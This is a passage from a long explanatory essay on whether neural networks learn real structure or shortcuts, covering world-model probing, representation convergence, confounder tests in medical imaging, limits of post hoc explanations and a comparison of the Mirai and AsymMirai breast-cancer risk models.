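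That method had an easier task. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so the network could not have worked out a planet's mass, or the force on it, from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two of the true forces from each test system. In another version, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal both masses. The formula was still wrong, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, so missing information about mass probably doesn't fully explain the error.

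Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. The trained transformer scored 0.703 for this consistency, where 1 is perfect, no better than the 0.708 of an untrained one. But when the new task was to identify which colour had more discs, the trained network reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%, so learning to predict moves had taught the network something useful about the board. They suggest that it tends to group boards by which moves are legal, which is all that its original training required.

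### Kepler instead of Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why Vafa's network failed. One problem was that Vafa's team had divided each input coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal map of space was too distorted to give the accurate distances that Newton's law requires.

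Liu's team gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. If the time between positions is a short interval Δt, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and continue along the curve.

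The researchers probed for both kinds of quantity. The table shows the share of variation that the best probes explained, where 1 is perfect:

| Positions the network could use | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network can find real structure without finding the law behind it. The networks given more positions predicted orbits more accurately but seemed less Newtonian. They had still learned more than an accident of the data, because planets do travel in ellipses. An ellipse reliably describes the path of a single planet around a star, but it is a poor guide to how several heavy bodies would pull on one another.

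The evidence that the network learned Newtonian mechanics has limits. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not report changing the network's internal representation of force to see whether the predicted orbit changed to match. Every star in their data also had the same gravitational pull, and if the pull had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out the acceleration. They tried a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more. They acknowledge that probing requires researchers to know what to look for, and that the network does not output a law.

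*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) also found that a network can get better at reporting a physical quantity without making better long-range predictions. Building physics into the prediction itself helped more reliably. When a learned equation of motion generated each step of a simulated pendulum's swing, the typical error in its angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

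### Do different networks find the same thing?

If separately trained networks develop the same internal representations, those representations might reflect real structure in the world. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks do converge in this way, and called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they are all approaching the same underlying structure.

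Researchers can measure how similar two networks are by comparing neighbours. They give both networks the same items, for example photographs to one and their captions to the other. For each item, they list the ten others with the most similar activations in each network. If the two lists share three items on average, the overlap is 30%. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items.

Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They worried that larger networks might look more alike by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 chances of a good match, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600. They shuffled the items to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, then corrected for it.

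*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the correction removed most of the trend for larger networks to have more similar overall arrangements. As networks grew, they still matched more often on which items were close together, but the distances between those items did not become more alike.

This doesn't rule out wider convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend, so the question remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what networks are converging towards. It also points out that similarity depends on which data researchers use for the comparison.

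Even perfect agreement between networks could come from shared data or similar training rather than real structure. Many networks learn from the same photographs and web pages, so they can pick up the same accidental patterns. Two networks trained on Zech's X-rays would probably both learn to recognise the hospitals' metal tokens, though the tokens are not a sign of pneumonia. Networks also have similar designs and training methods, which can favour the same easy features. In the experiment with pictures that looked mislabelled, even networks of different designs could use the same features that people couldn't see.

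Agreement between image and text networks is harder to explain this way, because pixels and words have few quirks in common. But people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. If they mostly photograph and describe cows in fields, both kinds of network may place cows close to grass, even though a cow on a beach is still a cow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the hypothesis could lead people to mistake spurious correlations for genuine representations of the world.

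### What do the activations represent?

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "represent". In the functional sense, an activation represents something if it helps produce the output. In the relational sense, it corresponds to something in the world, as each part of a scale model of a bridge corresponds to a part of the real bridge. Duede thinks researchers are often too quick to say that a network represents the world, because they treat evidence for the functional sense as if it established the relational one.

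One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy a material takes in or gives off when it forms. The researchers who built it saw that its first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers seemed to capture interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layers represent such things, then used that assumption to interpret the activations.

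He accepts that a network as a whole represents its subject, since its inputs and outputs stand for real things. But he thinks we should treat networks as highly idealised models. For example, physicists have simulated fluids as particles hopping between points on a grid. The simulation can reproduce how a fluid flows, but it would be wrong to infer that water moves on a grid. Similarly, a network that predicts well may have inner parts that correspond to nothing in particular.

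Duede also argues that in a network where every weight helps to represent everything, we have little reason to expect any single unit to have a meaning. The addition network shows that people can sometimes understand such a network anyway. Nanda's team found the dials by looking for patterns across many units, then showed that the network depended on them. Duede's claim is about deep networks in general, so one small exception doesn't refute it, but the exception does show that researchers can sometimes supply the justification he asks for.

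The Othello interventions partly answer his objection too. They show that the network uses the activations, which the researchers could compare with a real board, square by square. Researchers in the addition and orbit studies could compare activations with known mathematics and physics. Nobody has an equivalent reference for an electrocardiogram (ECG). If a probe found a pattern in the ECG network that seemed to track heart scarring, and changing it altered the predicted risk, researchers would still need scans or biopsies to establish that the pattern corresponded to scars.

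## What evidence would tell real structure from a shortcut?

Nobody has a list of the real patterns in an electrocardiogram to check a model against, so researchers have to test indirectly, using situations in which a real pattern and a shortcut would give different results. An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish them, because both would do well on it. The table lists nine tests and the result to expect under each explanation.

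| Test | If the pattern is real | If it is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| External validation: run the model on data from elsewhere | It still performs well | It does worse, unless the shortcut works there too |
| Matching or reweighting: make sick and healthy patients alike on suspected confounders | Most of its performance remains | Performance falls towards chance |
| Masking: hide the region that should matter | Performance falls to about chance | Performance stays well above chance |
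| Placebo outcome: try to predict something the pattern should have no bearing on | Performance is about chance | Performance may be well above chance |
| Confounder detector: train a second model to recognise only the suspected confounder | It can't separate sick from healthy | It can |
| Named feature: measure the feature without the network and test it alone | It predicts the outcome in new cases | It is plainly an accident, or fails in new cases |
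| Physical correlate: look for a bodily difference with another instrument | High-risk patients have it more often | They don't |
| Sealed test set: lock data away until the model is final | It performs well | It also performs well, if the data share a source |
| Prospective trial: let doctors act on the predictions | Patients may benefit | Patients probably don't benefit |

Results are often less clear than this because a model can use both real signs and shortcuts, as the pneumonia networks in Zech's study did.

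### Confounders that travel

Passing external validation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same confounder may be present in the new data.

Suppose that in every hospital, 70% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of other patients are too ill to walk to the X-ray room, so technicians bring a portable machine to their beds. By the formula used earlier for two hospitals, a model that recognises only portable X-rays has an AUC of

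½ + (0.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.75.

It would score 0.75 at any hospital with the same habits without detecting anything in the lungs.

Chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, cause a similar problem. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested a network called CheXNet on outside X-rays. CheXNet detected collapsed lungs poorly in patients without a tube and notably better in patients with one. An external test that mixed the two groups would therefore make the network look more useful than it is for undiagnosed patients.

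The COVID-19 networks lost half their performance at new hospitals, but some of what remained may also have come from confounders. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside data. If more men than women test positive at every hospital, recognising men could improve a model's performance at all of them. The researchers concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They did not measure how much each confounder contributed to performance at new hospitals.

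A model can also fail external validation for reasons other than a shortcut. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* mentions differences in equipment, laboratory tests and how hospitals code diagnoses. It cites a model for detecting abnormal chest X-rays that used the same cut-off on five datasets. The share of normal X-rays it correctly cleared ranged from 56.6% to 100%. Such a model may still rank patients well and only need a new cut-off, as the ECG network did in San Diego.

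DeGrave and colleagues checked one such explanation for their result. Some patients with COVID-19 have normal-looking lungs, and the outside data might have contained more of them. The researchers counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Performance still dropped, which makes a shortcut more likely.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2022) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave differently in new conditions, although people often treat them as interchangeable.

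To look for these differences, D'Amour and colleagues used *stress tests*, which test models in conditions that the ordinary test set doesn't cover. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. The networks did about equally well on held-out photographs, but their results diverged on artificially degraded ones. Ten networks trained on photographs of the retina also had similar held-out scores, but their results diverged on images from a type of camera not represented in their training data. The researchers found similar problems in language processing, genomics and predictions from health records.

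The held-out score didn't predict which networks would do worse on blurred pictures or a new camera, and a good external result for one network may not apply to another from the same program. A hospital that retrains a model should therefore repeat the external test, even if it changes only the seed. The networks that did worse weren't necessarily using shortcuts, since they may have learned real signs in a form that didn't carry over to the new images.

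### Removing the suspected clue

When researchers suspect a confounder, they can check whether the model still works once that confounder gives no information. One way is to match each sick patient with a similar healthy one, which reduced the Mount Sinai hip-fracture model's performance to chance. Another is to *reweight* the data, keeping every patient but counting some more than others.

In the earlier example of two hospitals, A sent 300 X-rays with pneumonia and 700 without, and B sent 20 and 980. If the researchers count each sick patient from B 15 times and each healthy patient from B 0.71 times, both hospitals have totals of 300 and 700, and a model that recognises only the hospital has an AUC of 0.5. This weighting makes the AUC estimate less precise, because 20 people now supply half the evidence about pneumonia. The 320 sick patients give only about as much precision as 75 equally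 weighted ones.

A third option is to leave out cases that contain the clue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.92, but about half of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain. The paper excluded every image with a drain and still reported AUCs above 0.94. Networks can therefore detect collapsed lungs without using drains, even if some rely on them.

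These methods work only for confounders that someone has thought of and recorded. They can also remove real signals. If heart scarring causes both the ECG pattern and sudden death, matching patients on scarring would make the pattern look useless.

### Do corrections work at other hospitals?

Researchers can also try to stop a network from learning a known shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such corrections transfer in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston using six methods, several of which were designed to reduce reliance on age, sex or race.

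The researchers looked for shortcuts by comparing how often a network missed disease in different groups. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected networks closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks with higher AUCs in Boston usually had higher AUCs elsewhere, but small gaps between groups carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they studied, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have *larger* gaps elsewhere.

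Choosing the network whose activations contained the least information about the characteristic led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. These gaps are only an indirect sign of shortcuts, since a disease may be harder to see in some groups. Still, a hospital can't assume that a correction made elsewhere will work on its own patients.

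### Hiding the lungs

If a network detects pneumonia from the lungs, covering the lungs should ruin its performance. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with the lungs hidden, and on images with everything except the lungs hidden.

Networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74 when a box covered the lungs. A logistic regression given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60, so the networks were using more than those three facts. Networks trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

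The same test gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A network that saw only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while one that saw the image with the disc covered had an AUC of 0.44, as expected if the useful information was in the disc.

Masking can mislead in at least three ways:

- Signs of disease may lie outside the hidden region. The heart is between the lungs, for example, so a network could detect an enlarged heart without seeing them. Sourget and colleagues asked a trainee radiologist to read 75 images, most of them masked, to see what a person could still diagnose.
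- The outline of the mask can be a clue. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one group of patients, the disc-only network separated the groups perfectly.
- A shortcut may be inside the region that should matter. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that hiding everything outside the lungs did not change networks' performance on a public collection called COVIDx. One of these networks found 80% of the COVID-19 cases in that collection but only 43% in another. The paper attributes the bias to differences in contrast and noise across the whole image.

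### A detector for the confounder

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a direct test for differences in contrast and sharpness. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease into two groups, altered the sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Since neither group showed disease, the network could learn only about sharpness. They trained another detector for contrast in the same way.

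The researchers tested the detectors on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to guessing. When the researchers altered the COVID-19 images, the AUCs rose to 1.00.

On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated patients with COVID-19 from the others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector scored 0.81. Neither had been trained to recognise COVID-19. On three other collections, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56.

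The researchers also trained networks to detect COVID-19 and compared their AUCs:

| Trained on | Same source | Wisconsin | Spain | Several institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Someone who saw only the scores on data from the same source would have chosen the wrong network.

A detector can find only the confounder it was built for, and finding it in the data doesn't show that a particular model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the confounder and see whether the prediction changes, much as the Othello researchers changed activations. DeGrave's team swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. A marker in the style more common among the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping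 random patches of the same size.

*RoentMod* describes software that makes larger edits, adding signs of one disease to a normal X-ray. On the edited X-rays, existing models often raised their predictions for other diseases too. This could be a shortcut, in which the models predict one disease from signs of another because the two often occur together. But the diseases may also look alike, or the software may have changed more of the image than its makers intended.

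### Outcomes that should be unpredictable

A placebo outcome is one that the proposed pattern should not predict. Researchers can test the finished model on such an outcome, as the ECG team did with deaths not caused by a dangerous heart rhythm. They can also train a new network on the same images to predict something the images should not reveal, such as whether people avoid refried beans.

A placebo test gives evidence about a finished model only if it uses that model. Training a new model to predict the placebo outcome shows only that the images contain information about such things as clinics and equipment, which the finished model may or may not use. A model can also pass a placebo test while relying on a confounder unrelated to the placebo. Some placebo outcomes are poorly chosen. Beer drinking, for example, may be partly predictable from knee size, a real property of the knee.

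Brandon Hill, who led the knee study, says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when people use models to discover new patterns in medicine. Blocking one shortcut led his team's networks to use another, so people should be cautious about any test that rules out confounders one at a time.

### Can an explanation reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

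Most of these tests require researchers to suspect something specific. A post hoc explanation would help if it could point to a shortcut nobody had thought of. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting shortcuts.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They kept only networks that relied on the planted signal, meaning that adding it to an image from another class changed the prediction to the class with the signal more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained sound networks, for which this happened less than 10% of the time.

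They tested three kinds of explanation:

- saliency maps;
- concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag";
- lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The maps and concept scores usually detected a shortcut that the researchers knew about and could see in the image. They were less reliable at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one, and on those images the explanations did not reliably distinguish the defective networks from the sound ones. The maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

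Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives their median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
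|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw maps or concept scores rated the defective model one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations may have helped a little. But they still gave the defective model a 3, which is a neutral answer. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject it.

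This fits the pneumonia study, in which saliency maps highlighted a visible word when Zech's team was already suspicious. The experiment tested only a few explanation methods on images, so other methods may do better. It did not test models designed to be interpretable.

### Explaining equally accurate models

Two 2026 papers examine whether explanations can distinguish between models that perform about equally well. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best for that dataset, 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. They then used two common methods, SHAP and LIME, to score how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

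SHAP ranked different features first for two models in only 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. In those cases, the researchers changed the top features slightly to test whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. The test failed in 76% of the housing cases and 66% of the wine cases, so differences between explanations were a poor guide to differences between models. LIME ranked the same feature first for almost every model, and it is unclear whether that feature dominated or LIME failed to detect differences.

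Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, studied models built to deceive SHAP and LIME, explanation methods that probe a model with artificial inputs. The models based their decisions about real people on race or gender but behaved differently on artificial inputs, so SHAP and LIME identified a harmless feature instead.

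Rawal and colleagues proposed a check called AXE. It takes the feature that an explanation ranks as most important, finds real cases with similar values of that feature, and tests whether the model's decisions on those cases predict its decision on the case being explained. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten comparisons. One older measure failed in three of the ten, and another failed in seven.

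AXE is useful against this kind of deception, but it can't solve the main problem with shortcuts because it uses only the model's decisions on real cases. If one network relies on the lungs and another on a marker, but they make the same decisions on every available X-ray, AXE will give any explanation the same score for both networks. Telling the networks apart requires new cases in which the lungs and the marker point to different answers.

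### From a named feature to a trial

If people can name what a network has found, they can measure it separately. Naming a feature may be enough to expose a shortcut, since the word "portable" is clearly not a sign of pneumonia. If the feature seems plausible, researchers can test whether it predicts the outcome in new patients. But a successful test supports only the named feature. The slurring in the ECG study explains a small part of the network's performance, so the rest could come from something else. A test may also fail because the researchers measured the feature badly.

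A physical correlate gives evidence from outside the original data. For the ECG network, this might be scarring on an MRI scan or in a biopsy. Researchers also need to examine low-risk patients, because subtle scarring might be common at their age. Whoever reads the scans shouldn't know which patients had high scores. Even a clear difference between the groups would not prove that the network detects scarring, since some other illness could affect both the score and the scarring.

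A sealed test set, like those in the ECG and mug-shot studies, guards against choosing a model that did well by luck. But a shortcut that is present in all the data from one source will work on the sealed set too. Sealed data from another hospital would test for both problems.

In a prospective study, researchers make predictions first and then wait to see what happens. If doctors don't see the predictions, the study still mainly tests prediction. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would have passed as long as hospitals kept sending asthma patients to intensive care, because the rule becomes dangerous only when doctors act on it.

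A randomised trial, in which some doctors use the model and others don't, tests whether acting on its predictions helps patients. A good result is strong evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't show that the pattern is real, because patients may benefit simply from getting more attention. The pattern could also be real even if the trial finds no benefit, since a network might correctly identify people at risk of sudden death whom a defibrillator can't save.

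### Combining the results

One way to combine several tests is Bayes' rule, which in this case says

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if real) / (chance of the result if a shortcut).

The following figures are invented to show how it works. Suppose someone thinks a pattern is equally likely to be real or a shortcut, so the odds are 1 to 1. A real pattern has a 0.9 chance of passing external validation, and a shortcut has a 0.4 chance because some confounders travel. If the pattern passes, the odds become

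0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25,

which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

Next, the researchers match patients on the suspected confounders. A real pattern has a 0.85 chance of passing this test and a shortcut a 0.1 chance. If the pattern passes again, the odds become

2.25 × 0.85 / 0.1 = 19.1,

or 95%. If it fails instead, the odds become 2.25 × 0.15/0.9 = 0.375, or 27%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a pattern is real or a shortcut, passing one test doesn't change its chance of passing the other. This is often untrue. A shortcut that works at many hospitals may come from something nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks to the technician, so matching would also miss it. If a shortcut that passed external validation had a 0.5 chance of passing the matched test, instead of 0.1, the final probability would be 79%.

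The starting probability also matters. With the original figures, someone who gave the pattern a 1% chance of being real would reach only 16% after both tests. That is one way to understand Hill's point about the burden of proof. It takes less evidence to show that a network has found a new use for a known sign of disease than to show that it has found something nobody had reason to expect.

### What would count against each side?

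Rudin's view would be hard to defend if good readable models kept falling short on patterns that had passed these tests. Failed attempts can't prove that no readable model would work, because a proof is possible only for a stated kind of model, as with small decision trees and the ten-switch light. But a failure is more convincing if experts in readable models had the same raw data, computing power and time as the black box's developers. The final test should use sealed data from new hospitals, with suspected confounders matched, so that the black box can't outperform the readable model by using a shortcut. The readable model should also include every useful feature that people have identified in the black box. If several teams tried this and a large gap remained, it would be hard to blame the gap on a lack of effort.

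Defenders of a black box could no longer claim that it had found real structure if its predictions depended on how patients were measured instead of on the patients themselves. To test this, researchers could record the same people's hearts on two manufacturers' machines on the same day. If the predicted risk changed substantially with the machine, at least part of the pattern would be an artefact. If performance also fell to chance once every patient was recorded on the same kind of machine, there would be little reason to think that the network had found anything else. Agreement between the machines would rule out only that artefact. Critics could reasonably ask about others, but they should be able to say which confounder they suspect and what result would change their minds.

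The heart-monitoring patches planned for the ECG study could provide such a test if some low-risk people wear them too. If people with high predicted risk had dangerous rhythms no more often than others of the same age and health, even over a long period, it would be hard to argue that the network detects a tendency towards those rhythms.

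## If the pattern is real, is the black box still needed?

Even if a pattern passes these tests and is real, a hospital still has to decide whether to use the black box that found it. That decision depends largely on the *residual advantage*, which is how much more accurate the black box is than the best readable model built for the same task. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from breast cancer research, where Rudin's group built a simpler model to match a black box from Barzilay's group.

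### Mirai and AsymMirai

The black box is Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer one to five years ahead. It followed an earlier mammography network built by Barzilay and Lehman. Mirai uses the four standard pictures from a screening visit, two of each breast. A convolutional network, which detects local visual features, turns each picture into numbers, and a transformer combines those numbers into a risk estimate. Mirai's developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients and tested it at seven hospitals on three continents.

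Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) describe in *AsymMirai* how Rudin's group worked out what Mirai was relying on. The group tried it on public image collections that showed only one breast, using a mirror image in place of the other. Mirai rated all of these cases as low risk. The researchers then mirrored images from complete examinations, and the scores stayed low even when an image contained a lesion that needed attention. Mirai apparently predicts a high risk only when the two breasts differ.

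They built AsymMirai on that difference alone. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network but drops the transformer. At each place in the picture, the model subtracts the left breast's features from the right's, which gives a list of differences d. It multiplies d by a table of learned weights W and takes the length of the result, ‖Wd‖, as the score for that place. Roughly, the final risk score is

½ × (highest score in the view from above + highest score in the angled side view).

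The study used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory University in Atlanta. The researchers compared the two models on patients not used in training, 16,314 for one-year risk and 5,419 for five-year risk. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 at one year and 0.66 at five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.68 at one year and 0.70 at five, so each score accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the other. AsymMirai is therefore more an alternative to Mirai than an interpretable version of it.

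### How much did the simpler model recover?

One rough measure is the share of Mirai's above-chance AUC that AsymMirai recovered:

(0.79 − 0.5) / (0.84 − 0.5) = 85% at one year

(0.66 − 0.5) / (0.71 − 0.5) = 76% at five years.

Two later studies retested both models. *VMRA-MaR* (Sun, Thrun and Kampffmeyer, 2025) used mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. *SideAge-RiskNet* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a public subset of the Emory data and 248 examinations from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles.

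| Patients | Years ahead | AsymMirai | Mirai | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory (original study) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 85% |
| | 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 76% |
| Karolinska | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 71% |
| | 5 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 52% |
| Emory (public subset) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 64% |
| | 5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Cedars-Sinai | 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 88% |
| | 5 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 23% |

The original study reports the most favourable five-year results for AsymMirai. Rudin's group had trained AsymMirai's weights on other Emory patients, whereas Mirai came from a hospital in Boston, so AsymMirai had an advantage in that study. The Cedars-Sinai sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but the Swedish one included 873 women with cancer. Both later teams were promoting their own models, so they had little reason to favour either Mirai or AsymMirai. The one-year figures are weaker evidence of prediction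 than they seem, because some of those cancers may already have been present at the time of the mammogram.

These percentages are crude. AUC weighs every pair of patients equally, though a screening programme may care only about the riskiest tenth. The percentages are also uncertain. The 95% interval for AsymMirai's five-year AUC in the original study runs from 0.63 to 0.69, which would put the share anywhere from 62% to 90% even if Mirai's AUC were known exactly. The biggest problem is that the percentages measure only how much of what Mirai found AsymMirai recovers, and Mirai may have missed a lot.

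### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a more principled measure. (Mullainathan was again one of the team.) They define a model's *completeness* as

(error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest possible error).

A naive guess is wrong on 50% of the records of the staircase light with two switches, the best linear model on 30%, and the small decision tree on 10%, the lowest possible error. The linear model is therefore (50 − 30)/(50 − 10) = 50% complete. The tree is 100% complete because its remaining errors are unpredictable.

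Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model predicts badly because the problem is noisy or because the model is poor. In Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, the best model of the mistakes people make when they try to produce random sequences was 24% complete. A leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, although its predictions often had large errors.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table that stores the best prediction for each combination of inputs. This works when the same combinations repeat often, as they do with two switches. No two mammograms are identical, so nobody can build such a table for Mirai. They note that another learning algorithm can replace the table, but it gives only a lower bound on the achievable accuracy.

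AsymMirai's share depends a lot on the choice of benchmark. Ding and colleagues' network had a five-year AUC of 0.82 on the public Emory subset before they added the feature their paper is about. Measured against that version instead of Mirai, AsymMirai's share drops from 60% to 41%. Some of the difference doesn't come from the images, because Ding and colleagues' network also received clinical information and had trained on Emory patients.

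A high completeness score is also less impressive if the model could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of how many conceivable patterns a model rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead changes the completeness measure itself, so that a theory scores lower if many of its possible settings fit badly. AsymMirai's theory that cancer risk comes from differences between the breasts is less restrictive than it sounds, because a neural network determines what counts as a difference.

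### Can people read AsymMirai?

RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer* describes AsymMirai as built on the deep-learning "front end" of Mirai. Whether AsymMirai counts as interpretable therefore depends on how much of its internal computation someone needs to understand.

For each patient, AsymMirai draws a red box around the place where the breasts differ most. The box is more trustworthy than a saliency map because it marks the comparison that produced the score. A radiologist can see when the model has picked out an implant or a badly positioned breast, but she can't see which property of the tissue the front end measured or why that property should matter.

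*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A network has *inference opacity* if experts cannot say why an input leads to an output, and *training opacity* if they cannot say how the training data led to the network's weights. AsymMirai removes some of Mirai's inference opacity but leaves the front end's training opacity unchanged.

A stricter test is to measure the asymmetry without a neural network. Balagurunathan, Egan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fourier analysis of bilateral breast asymmetry*, using a standard mathematical method that breaks an image into waves. Their measure predicted short-term risk with an AUC of 0.63 on ordinary digital mammograms. It did better on raw images, which haven't been processed for radiologists to read, where the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.67 to 0.76. These figures aren't directly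 comparable with AsymMirai's because the patients were different, but they are good evidence that the asymmetry is in the breasts and not only in Mirai's features.

It is also unclear how hidden the pattern was. Donnelly told RSNA that doctors had previously used differences between the breasts only to detect cancer, not to predict it. Yet *STA-Risk* (2025) cites earlier work that linked simple measures, such as a difference in density between the breasts, to short-term risk. Mirai may have contributed a better way to measure something specialists already suspected.

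### What could the gap consist of?

Even on the original figures, the gap between Mirai and AsymMirai is large enough to matter. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports a five-year AUC of 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical model. At Emory, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.05 lower than Mirai's, a difference nearly as large as Mirai's lead over the clinical model in that comparison.

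The gap between Mirai and AsymMirai could come from other real patterns, such as dense tissue, which raises a woman's risk of cancer. If both breasts are equally dense, subtraction largely cancels the density out, so AsymMirai can't make full use of it. The mirror test suggests that density alone doesn't lead Mirai to predict a high risk, but density could still change the prediction when the breasts differ. Radiologists already grade density, so this part of the gap would come from a real pattern that isn't hidden. Adding the grade to AsymMirai would show how much of the gap density explains.

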